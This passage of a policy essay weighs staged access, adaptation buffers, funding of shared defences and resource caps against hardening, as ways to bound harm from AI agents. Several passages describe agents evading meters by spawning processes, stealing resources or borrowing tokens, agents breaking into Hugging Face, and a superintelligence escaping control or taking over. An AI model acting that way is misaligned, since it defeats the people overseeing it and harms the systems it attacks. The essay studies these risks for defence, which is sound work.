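If each user has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% with 50 users and over 99% with 5,000. A staged system that admits every legitimate scientist in a large field is therefore unlikely to keep anything secret for long, unless it also makes copying difficult. Trusted research environments try to do this by never letting users hold the data, and an API does the same for a model's weights. Where users have to hold the secret, as with the PHP flaws, even a small group may fail to keep it for two more days.

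The next objection is that restrictions slow useful research, perhaps when it matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the same University of Virginia blog, describes a scenario in which the data levels were in force at the start of 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. By the companion paper's definitions, even the genome would probably have been BDL-1.

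Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions during an outbreak. But as the blog post points out, a panel would have had to decide to lift them in January, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. The panel might not have met by then.

The lower levels would probably have slowed coronavirus research very little. GISAID requires registration, and laboratories still used it to share millions of coronavirus genomes. Requiring approval for each use is much more likely to cause delays. To avoid them, the restrictions could lift automatically whenever a new virus starts infecting people, and the panel would have to meet only if it wanted to reinstate them. Some dangerous data would then become permanently public because of outbreaks that never spread widely. That seems acceptable given the harm COVID-19 did, but it would leave a large gap in the system.

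Restrictions can also exclude people unfairly. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that checks would favour established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A web page and a list of publications are easy to check, but a competent scientist may have neither. Some researchers may be afraid to identify themselves to a government that could cut their funding.

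Bloomfield and colleagues describe a bad precedent in the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, and applicants have little or no means of appeal. Deadlines, appeals and human reviewers who can accept unusual evidence would help, though they add to the cost. The World Health Organization has a concern that is harder to address. It considers sharing pathogen genomes essential for detecting and responding to epidemics, and a country that sends samples abroad may stop doing so if its own scientists can't access the results.

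### When others can work it out for themselves

Withholding knowledge achieves little if someone else soon discovers it. How soon that happens depends mainly on the money, labor and time the discovery takes. Several teams found the PHP flaw at about the same time, so keeping such a flaw secret makes sense only while someone is preparing the fix. Functional data on viruses are better suited to long-term restriction because producing them requires laboratories, trained staff and a lot of time, though this advantage may shrink. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes functional data as a current barrier to better biological models, but also notes that automated laboratories, which researchers can rent remotely, are doing more of the work of producing them.

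Keeping a weakness secret, however well, does not fix it. A patched server resists even attackers who know about the old flaw, but if the flaw is only kept secret, anyone who learns how to exploit it can break in as easily as before. All the protection is lost at once if the secret gets out.

This puts staged access somewhere between changing the world and restricting the agent. Restricting a dataset changes the agent's surroundings, but only by limiting what the agent can learn. Filtering a model's training data changes the agent itself. DNA screening is much closer to the other defender-side measures. A company can refuse an order whatever the customer knows, so screening still has some effect after a leak.

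Hiding a leverage point lowers the worst case only for agents that can't find it by themselves. An AI agent that is good at research may work it out from public information without any leak, so staged access can't bound its impact.

Staged access can still be very valuable if defenders use the time to remove the weakness. Anthropic's partners could look for flaws in their own software and fix them, and after each fix, keeping the flaw secret no longer mattered much. Biology offers fewer such opportunities. DNA companies updated their screening programs after the 2025 study, but nobody can patch the human immune system, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

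## How much time defenders have, and who pays

Project Glasswing's partners had a head start because almost nobody else could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this kind of head start an *adaptation buffer*. It is the time defenders have to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears in the most advanced models and before it becomes widely available.

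The buffer ends because matching a capability soon becomes much cheaper than reaching it first. Toner notes that a task needing a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. The delay may be shorter for general performance. Models that fit on consumer hardware catch up with the leading models within a year, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of work on the subject by the research group Epoch AI.

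Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay releasing models that anyone can download, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a small example of such a delay. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said its model GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

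### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so the buffer for a given capability ends roughly when the first open-weight model with that capability is released. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, testers match a new open model to a closed model with similar performance and count the months between their releases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, lags behind closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months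 older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has published similar estimates. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model (CAISI, 2026), and GLM-5.2, the model that AISI tested (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Kumari (2026) reports CAISI's result for GLM-5.3 in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Epoch AI has measured the lag in general ability, and Barry gives Epoch AI's figure for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

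| Tester | Date | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months overall |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | 4 months overall |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months on cyber |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months on cyber |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months on cyber |

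The last two rows differ on whether an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview, which came out about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared in August. A four-month lag would mean that GLM-5.3 has caught up, while a lag of six or seven months would mean that it only matches models older than Mythos Preview.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that models with comparable abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the comparison, but some of the results support it. Kumari reports that in a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

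GLM-5.3 did much worse at running a whole attack. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. By then, defenders' buffer had probably ended for writing exploits, but it had not yet ended for long attacks.

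Closed models' lead over open ones may not last much longer, even for long attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a November WIRED report on simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals, and an OpenAI model available only to vetted customers achieved 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model achieved 27. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in another test that month, two open models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws in web applications, though the test didn't include any of Anthropic's models.

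Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for hacking, though it may be a little short. The figure provides little evidence about biology, since AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities.

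### Which defences fit inside the buffer

If a defence takes *t* months to put in place and the buffer lasts *b* months, defenders have to start at least *t − b* months before the capability appears to finish before the buffer ends. With a five-month buffer, they can start a two-month job up to three months after the capability appears, but they have to start a four-year job at least 43 months before.

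Most of the time figures below come from cases already described. The patching figure is from Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* and covers flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% remained unfixed after a year.

| Defence | Time needed | Fits in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
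| Writing one patch | About two weeks for a serious open-source flaw | Yes, if the maintainers aren't overloaded |
| Installing patches across organisations | 55 days for half, over a year for the last few | Mostly |
| Translating one well-tested program into Rust | 11 days for Bun | Yes, but users still have to switch |
| Translating the main open-source components | About four years in the Great Refactor's plan | No |
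| Moving an operating system's new code to safer languages | Five years for an 84% fall in Android's memory-safety flaws | No |
| Changing a grid's voltage rules | Years in Spain, plus time to adapt the plants | No |
| Agreeing tiers for hazardous data | About a year from conference to proposal, with rules still to come | No |

Spain's old voltage procedure dated from 2000, but regulators approved a new one in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout. Most of the delay came before anyone thought the problem was urgent, and regulators could move quickly afterwards because a proposal already existed. Biologists and officials could likewise write the rules for data tiers now, even if no legislature will pass them until something goes wrong.

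Defenders seem to use the time they get. Mediafax reproduces a post about a study of 13 large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology companies, which weren't allowed early access, but only about 40% more than 26 large firms from other countries. The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth because those 26 firms are more like the American ones, although Anthropic chose the 13 and may have picked firms that were already improving. Some of the disclosed flaws may also not have been fixed.

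Smaller organisations adapt more slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A hospital outside the early-access programmes also can't use the new model during the buffer. It can only install fixes made by others and disconnect what it doesn't need.

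When the buffer ends, defenders have far less time for each new flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For each of six releases, the model produced a working attack in under two days, while Firefox updates once a week. Similar attempts against Chrome failed, so this isn't yet true of all software. But an organisation that takes 55 days to install half of its patches will be exposed to any attack that works.

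For this reason, fixing the current list of flaws may be a less valuable use of a buffer than learning to install updates faster. A company that spends the five months learning to install updates within a day will still benefit when the next model appears. Ament and colleagues also want developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, which costs much less than rewriting code.

### No buffer against a developer's own agent

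The measurements above apply to attackers who have to wait for an open model. A frontier developer's own agent has a new capability as soon as it exists anywhere, so *b* is zero and any defence against that agent has to be finished beforehand. The same is true for a dishonest employee or a thief who copies the weights early. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, and she is less hopeful about adapting to them.

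In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. GLM-5.2 was an open model several months behind the frontier. Defences that take a long time to build, such as separating networks and removing memory errors, are more useful to a defender in that position than a rush of patches, because they can be in place before anyone knows what the next model can do.

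### Why shared defences are short of money

Since the slow defences have to start early, somebody has to pay for them before any threat is visible. Suppose fixing a shared component properly would cost $500,000 and save each of 10,000 companies $1,000 in expected losses. The total saving is $10 million, but no company would gain by paying for the fix alone, and each would prefer that another company did.

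In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimate that rewriting the most widely used open-source code would cost about $4 billion, and that companies would spend about $8.8 trillion if each had to write its own version. Yet OpenSSL, which encrypted a large share of web traffic, received about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers found its Heartbleed flaw in 2014.

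Users eventually pay for flaws in the software they rely on, less efficiently than if they had funded its maintenance. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that a single federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw in Log4j, a component that volunteers maintained. At $60 an hour, that is about $2 million for one user.

Funding shared code doesn't solve every case. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), distinguishes systems whose safety depends on the best effort anyone makes from systems whose safety depends on the worst. A software library is close to the first kind, since one good fix can protect everyone who uses it. Spain's grid in 2025 was closer to the second, because each plant that disconnected too early raised the voltage for the others. Careful owners couldn't make up for that by spending more on their own plants.

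In much of the United States, utilities also can't raise prices to cover new spending until a state commission approves, and a full review often takes most of a year, which is longer than the buffer. A utility that spends the money first risks not getting it back. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began letting utilities it regulates seek better terms for recovering the cost of voluntary cybersecurity work, but states regulate most local distribution networks.

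### Who pays now

The largest promise is from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its October 2025 statement, *Built to Benefit Everyone*, commits a combined $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to technical solutions for AI resilience. The statement doesn't specify how much will go to resilience or set a deadline. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across several areas.

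Other commitments are much smaller.

| Payer | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Credits for using Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4 million | Donations to open-source security organisations |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $10 million | Credits for cyber defence |
| DARPA, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | Prizes for programs that find and patch flaws |
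| UK government, from 2024 | £8.5 million | Research grants on protecting society from AI risks |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, 2022–2024 | Over €20 million | Contracts to maintain open-source components |

Credits pay for running a model, which can help a maintainer draft a fix or write tests, but they don't pay for the maintainer's time. At IFP's assumed cost of $3,000 per fix, clearing Glasswing's backlog of 4,458 reported flaws would cost about $13 million. That is more than three times Anthropic's cash donations and about 0.05% of the OpenAI Foundation's commitment. Even with the money, the work would take a while because few people know each component well enough to change it safely.

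The German fund is small, but it comes closest to paying for what is missing, because it hires people to maintain components that many others depend on, including when there is no emergency.

### Liability, mandates and pooled funds

One proposed remedy is to make software companies pay for the harm caused by flaws in their software. Some evidence suggests that liability changes behaviour. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare how banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks generally had to refund the customer unless they could show the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually refuse. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had less reason to take complaints seriously.

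Software companies mostly limit their liability by contract. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, its lawyers told Delta that the contract capped any payment at a few million dollars. Delta put its losses at $500 million and sued. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product from December 2026, so people who suffer injury or property damage can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive exempts open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. This exemption is sensible because volunteers facing lawsuits would probably stop publishing their code. A company that sells a product containing that code can still be liable.

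Liability works less well for the largest harms, which matter most when limiting an agent's worst-case impact. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a failure would cost ten times what the company is worth or a hundred times.

Mandates suit systems where the least careful member endangers everyone else. They would also end the disadvantage that DNA companies face if they screen orders voluntarily. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deal with flaws in digital products, normally for at least five years after selling them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes, so volunteer maintainers should receive some fixes written by paid staff. Most of the duties don't start until December 2027, more than five years after the European Commission proposed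 the law.

A mandate can also fail if it comes without funding. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect public water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, arguing among other things that small utilities couldn't afford to comply, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. Rules like this probably need to come with grants for the smallest operators.

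For shared code, a pooled fund addresses the problem most directly, since the companies that benefit split the cost. After Heartbleed, a group of technology companies pledged about $3.9 million over three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for more developers on OpenSSL and a few other projects. But donors tend to fund whatever failed most recently, and the next flaw on that scale was found in 2021 in Log4j, which was still mostly the work of volunteers.

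A better fund would prioritize components that many systems depend on and few people maintain, and would pay for several years at a time. A compulsory levy on companies that sell software or AI models would be steadier than donations, but it would need legislation, which takes much longer than five months. Until then, a voluntary fund could sign contracts with maintainers in advance, so that they are free to start fixing flaws when a new model produces hundreds of reports.

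## Hardening the world compared with metering the agent

Capping the agent looks attractive because shared defences take years to build and somebody has to pay for them. A company can meter its own agents within days, without waiting for a grid operator or a volunteer programmer. Whether a cap can replace shared defences depends partly on how much of an agent's resource use a meter can record.

### What a meter counts

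A meter can count computation, money, time and actions, but these measures don't track results closely, or even each other. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) recorded what several AI agents spent on ten tasks, each of which was to find an input that would crash a program with a known flaw. Two of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, inside different software. OpenCode completed all ten tasks for $8.58 in just under two hours, while Cybench completed five for $49.34 in more than 13 hours. Each success cost 86 cents with OpenCode and almost $10 with Cybench, so a cap strict enough to stop Cybench could let OpenCode finish.

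Time can also fall while cost rises. When Lu and Chen gave a third agent, Codex, a tool that suggests likely flaws, its total time fell by 77% but its total cost rose by 15%. They ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between OpenCode and Cybench is more than elevenfold.

A fixed cap also allows more work as tools improve. Lu and Chen built a tool that helps agents keep track of what they have learned about a program. It reduced costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without lowering their success rates. The same budget would pay for roughly 22% to 31% more work.

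### Borrowed and stolen resources

An agent can also use resources that its meter doesn't record. One recorded action can start a program that performs a million more, and that program can keep running on a server after the agent's own time runs out. At PocketOS, the agent used a token someone else had created. An agent that uses a published exploit benefits from work another attacker has already done, and an agent that persuades a person to help uses that person's time.

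Stolen resources are the most serious gap, because an agent can use them to steal more. Suppose an agent gains *r* units of other people's resources for each unit it spends. With a cap of R, it spends its own R units, then the rR units it has stolen, then the r²R units it steals with those, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

**R × (1 + r + r² + …) = R / (1 − r)**

With a cap of 100 units, the agent can use 200 in total if r is 0.5, and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the cap does not limit the total, and the agent can continue until there is nothing left to take. This is the same sum as in the cascade model, with stolen resources in place of failures.

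Securing computers and accounts lowers r, so a cap depends on these defensive measures even to limit what an agent uses. The meter also has to control the agent, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which wasn't connected to the system that sent its orders.

### Coverage, verification and cost

| | Metering | Defender-side measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those whose operators use a meter | Any agent that reaches the protected system |
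| Who has to act | Companies that build or run agents | The owners of each system that needs protection |
| What people can check | That recorded consumption stayed below the cap | That a known weakness is gone |
| Cost to ordinary users | Agents stop before finishing long jobs | Delays, extra checks and higher prices |
| Effect on an agent looking for weaknesses | It has less time to look | It has to use the next-best weakness |

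The main disadvantage of metering is that it doesn't cover every model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a meter, and so can a thief who copies a closed one. A repaired server resists attacks from metered and unmetered models alike. The advantage of metering is that far fewer people need to act, at least while a handful of companies build the most capable models.

Neither strategy allows a complete check. A company can show auditors its meter readings but can't prove that nobody is running an unmetered copy of the agent. A system's owner can test that a repair works but can't rule out other weaknesses.

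A cap restricts everyone with a long job, including defenders. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent just under $20,000 searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A $1,000 cap on every user would have stopped that search along with an attacker's. Exempting defenders would require someone to decide who counts as one, which brings back the problems of staged access. The burden of defender-side measures varies much more. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions barely affects an ordinary customer, while splitting a power grid means that every part needs its own reserves.

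### Five leverage points and one cap

An invented example shows how differently the two strategies reduce harm. Suppose a system has five leverage points, with gains of 1,000, 900, 800, 50 and 10, and an agent can spend at most 100 units of resources. An agent that wants to do as much harm as possible will spend all 100 units at the first leverage point and do 100,000 units of harm. This is the bound B + G × R with B = 0, G = 1,000 and R = 100.

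Suppose instead that a random fault makes an agent waste its 100 units at one of the five points, each equally likely. A fault at a point that defenders have removed does no harm. The average gain is 552, so the average harm is 55,200.

| Change | Worst-case harm | Average harm from random faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 55,200 |
| Remove the first leverage point | 90,000 (10% less) | 35,200 (36% less) |
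| Remove the first three | 5,000 (95% less) | 1,200 (98% less) |
| Halve the cap | 50,000 (50% less) | 27,600 (50% less) |

Halving the cap takes effect immediately and doesn't require knowing where the leverage points are. Removing the worst leverage point seems hardly worthwhile, because the next is nearly as bad, and after two removals the worst case is still 80,000. The third removal lowers it to 5,000, so it looks far more valuable than the others, but it would have achieved nothing without them. Someone who judged the work by how much each repair lowered the worst case might give up after the second.

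To get the same 95% reduction from the cap alone, the operator would have to lower it to 5 units, and the agent could then do very little useful work.

The example assumes that defenders know which three leverage points are the worst. If they remove three at random, they reduce the average harm by 60% but the worst case by only 16.5% on average. They pick the worst three in one attempt out of ten. In four out of ten they leave the worst one in place, so the worst case doesn't change.

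### Why accidents are a poor guide to attacks

Each leverage point has a gain *g* and a probability *p* that an accident strikes there. The average gain of an accident is the sum of p × g over all the points. Each repair lowers that sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the other points. An agent that searches successfully gets the largest remaining *g*, so repairing any other point doesn't affect the agent's gain.

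Engineers who learn from accidents naturally work on points where p × g is large. A weakness that almost never causes an accident hardly contributes to the sum, even if its gain is enormous. It may also be missing from the records.

Accident records can also make a combination of safeguards look better than it is. If two safeguards each fail independently in one accident out of 100, both fail in one out of 10,000. But an attacker can look for a situation in which neither works.

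Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run, and used it to take complete control of a machine from the internet, with no human help after the first request. FreeBSD has protections that normally make such an attack difficult, but none happened to apply to that code. The researchers might have concluded from reading the code that nobody could exploit the flaw.

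Defences designed for accidents, such as load shedding, can still help against an agent that searches for weaknesses. But the reduction in average harm, 36% in the example, is not a valid estimate of the protection against an attacker, which was 10%.

### How hardening can make a cap useful

Finding a leverage point uses resources too. Suppose an agent has a cap of 1,000 units and needs 200 to find a usable flaw. The cap is almost useless, because the agent has 800 units left to exploit what it finds. If finding a flaw takes 2,000 units after hardening, the same cap stops the agent before it finds one. The cap is still needed after hardening, because an agent with unlimited resources could use the 2,000 units and find the flaw anyway.

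That calculation treats the cost as fixed, but searches depend on luck. If each unit of effort has the same small chance of success and a flaw costs *s* units to find on average, an agent with cap R finds it with a probability of

**1 − e^(−R/s)**

With R at 1,000, the chance is over 99% when s is 200 and about 39% when s is 2,000. Together, hardening and the cap still help a great deal, but they don't block the search. Reducing the chance to 1% would require a cap of about 20 units.

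The cap also has to apply to the combined resources of all the agents working for one person. Ten agents with 1,000 units each have 10,000 between them, which brings the chance of finding the flaw back above 99%.

Defenders can use the same search tools with a larger budget. Suppose they spend 20 times the agent's cap looking for flaws and fix everything they find. An easy flaw will probably not survive their search, and the agent probably can't afford to find a hard one. The greatest danger comes from flaws of intermediate difficulty, but even there the chance that a flaw escapes the defenders and the agent then finds it is

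**(20/21)²⁰ × (1/21)**

or about 1.8%. With a hundred such flaws, however, the agent would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one. The calculation also assumes that somebody fixes what the defenders find, which Glasswing's backlog makes doubtful.

### What AI-found flaws have cost

Published costs provide a rough test of these numbers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figure for the known Linux flaw, and the rest come from Lu and Chen or from Carlini and colleagues.

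| Task | Cost of using the model |
|---|---|
| Crash a program through a known flaw, with the starting point given | 86 cents per success for the cheapest agent |
| Turn a known Linux flaw into complete control of a machine | Under $2,000 |
| Find several flaws in FFmpeg, a video library | About $10,000 for several hundred runs |
| Find a serious flaw in OpenBSD, plus several dozen other results | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |

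The OpenBSD run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If finding the flaw costs $20,000 on average, the formula gives an agent with a $1,000 cap about a 5% chance of finding it, and twenty such agents together a 63% chance. A $1,000 cap would therefore be useful against new flaws in well-tested software, as long as an attacker couldn't run many agents. It wouldn't help much against known flaws, which cost far less to exploit. Even Ye and Tan's sample budget of $5 would pay for several of the cheapest successes.

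There is also some evidence that hardening raises the cost of an attack. Mythos Preview broke into FreeBSD from the internet after several hours of work. It also found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, but failed to exploit them even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to Linux's layers of defence. If each scan cost as much as an OpenBSD run, the scans would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. The comparison isn't controlled, because Linux differs from FreeBSD in other ways, but this is the kind of difference the 200-to-2,000 example requires.

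*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent worked out the cause of a Linux crash in several hours, then spent two days trying and failing to get past one of the kernel's built-in checks. A human expert found a way around the check, and the agent completed the exploit. The expert's idea was probably the most valuable resource in the attack, and a meter on the agent would not have recorded it.

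The difficulty may not last. Mythos Preview has since combined flaws to write nearly a dozen Linux exploits, although these require an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. In another test, it turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. If an attempt cost the same with both models, the average cost of a success fell by a factor of about 90, which would more than cancel a tenfold increase from hardening. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic ran the test itself, without Firefox's sandbox and other protections, and that nobody has independently replicated it. The test therefore shows how much the model had improved at one step of an attack, but doesn't establish what attacking a normal browser would cost.

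Carlini and colleagues expect tedium to become a weaker defence, because a model can get through tedious work quickly. They have more confidence in hard barriers, such as placing the kernel at a random location in memory, though Mythos Preview got past that one by using a second flaw to find the location. A cap makes tedium a more useful defence again, because every step uses up part of the agent's budget. An attacker without a cap pays only for computing, which keeps getting cheaper.

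*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) is more hopeful about the economics. It argues that attackers used to pay the highest prices for flaws because they could profit from them directly. AI lowers the cost of work that defenders need too, such as understanding unfamiliar code, drafting fixes and writing reports that maintainers can act on. This favours defenders only if they can also test and install the fixes quickly.

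### The case for adaptation and resilience

People who favour defender-side measures often start by arguing that it is hard to meter every developer's models. Bernardi and colleagues point out that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Each new developer would also have to install a meter. Controls on models also block good uses, for example when removing knowledge of viruses makes a model less useful to medical students.

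*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account by one of the same researchers, uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped, and nobody had to make cars slower. The precedent is encouraging for accidents but probably too optimistic for hostile agents, because drivers rarely look for the weakest point in a road system. Bernardi and colleagues partly answer this by describing adaptation as a continuous cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it worked. A defender who keeps repeating the cycle may reach the third leverage point in the example, where most of the benefit is.

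In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, and they think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. One discovery that made training cheaper could overwhelm a society that had relied on restrictions. Resilience doesn't fail all at once because it consists of many separate defences.

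Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders ended up benefiting most. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such transitions can be painful, since early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and they support giving defenders early access. They argue mainly against bans and licences, which are much more intrusive than a meter, but their argument about coverage applies to metering too.

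The weak point of their proposal is that it requires so many people to act. They say that the American government is bad at the necessary legislation, funding and coordination, and that this makes restrictions on a few companies tempting. The shortage of money for shared software supports their view, and also suggests that a government could announce a resilience policy and achieve very little.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy. It gives two reasons: experts disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether faster progress is desirable, and waiting to see what happens would leave society unprepared. Another RAND paper adds that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems. If AI progress turns out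 to be slow, stronger software and grids are still useful against ordinary criminals and storms, whereas a strict cap would have delayed useful work for little benefit. The ability to recover is less reassuring when the harm is permanent, as when people die.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more ambitious claim in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). It responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin's best argument is that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely change. If AI can fill fields with factories by 2030, he argues, a slightly weaker AI should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

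In Buterin's biological example, the cascade model's k is the average number of people each infected person infects. He guesses that cleaner air could divide k by 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together they would divide it by 18. Measles has a k of about 12 to 18 among people with no immunity, so its k would fall to between 0.7 and 1, and outbreaks would tend to die out.

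Buterin estimates that the measures together would probably cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. A tenfold cut would lower the reproduction number of measles to between 1.2 and 1.8, so it would still spread without vaccination. The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. But his argument doesn't depend on a perfect defence, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position and something to lose.

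He is also optimistic that developers will eventually find nearly all the flaws in critical software before they release it. He relies partly on a trend in error rates that an AI research tool compiled, which is weak evidence. The case for defensive technology is stronger when it is based on removing whole classes of errors, as Android did by moving to Rust.

Buterin says these defences work only if the AI doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for security, break into every defence at once, or persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He thinks all three conditions can be met if several groups have AI systems nearly as capable as the best one, so he worries about one company or country getting far ahead, even with good intentions.

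### Whether a stronger agent would find what is left

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when possible. But society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thinks *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is similar. It may be acceptable for weaker AI systems to have bad goals, but the most powerful systems must have good goals, because a stronger system could think of a strategy the defenders had missed.

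The example with five leverage points shows how serious this objection is. Suppose there is an unnoticed sixth point with a gain of 950. Defenders remove the first three and believe that the worst case is 5,000, but an agent that finds the sixth can cause harm of 95,000. Halving the agent's resource cap still halves the harm, because the cap limits harm even through leverage points that nobody knows about. But a superintelligent agent might be good at escaping its meter or stealing resources, so metering isn't a safe answer to the objection either.

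Removing a whole class of flaws is better than removing them one by one, because it also covers flaws in that class that nobody has found. Separation helps in the same way. Keeping a power station disconnected from a network protects the station even from undiscovered flaws. An agent might still find a route the defenders didn't plan for, such as persuading an employee to carry a file across.

Abram Demski, commenting on the same page, says that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people could predict. He adds that, in the scenario, the best AI systems are working together and would develop the defensive technology themselves, so they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version.

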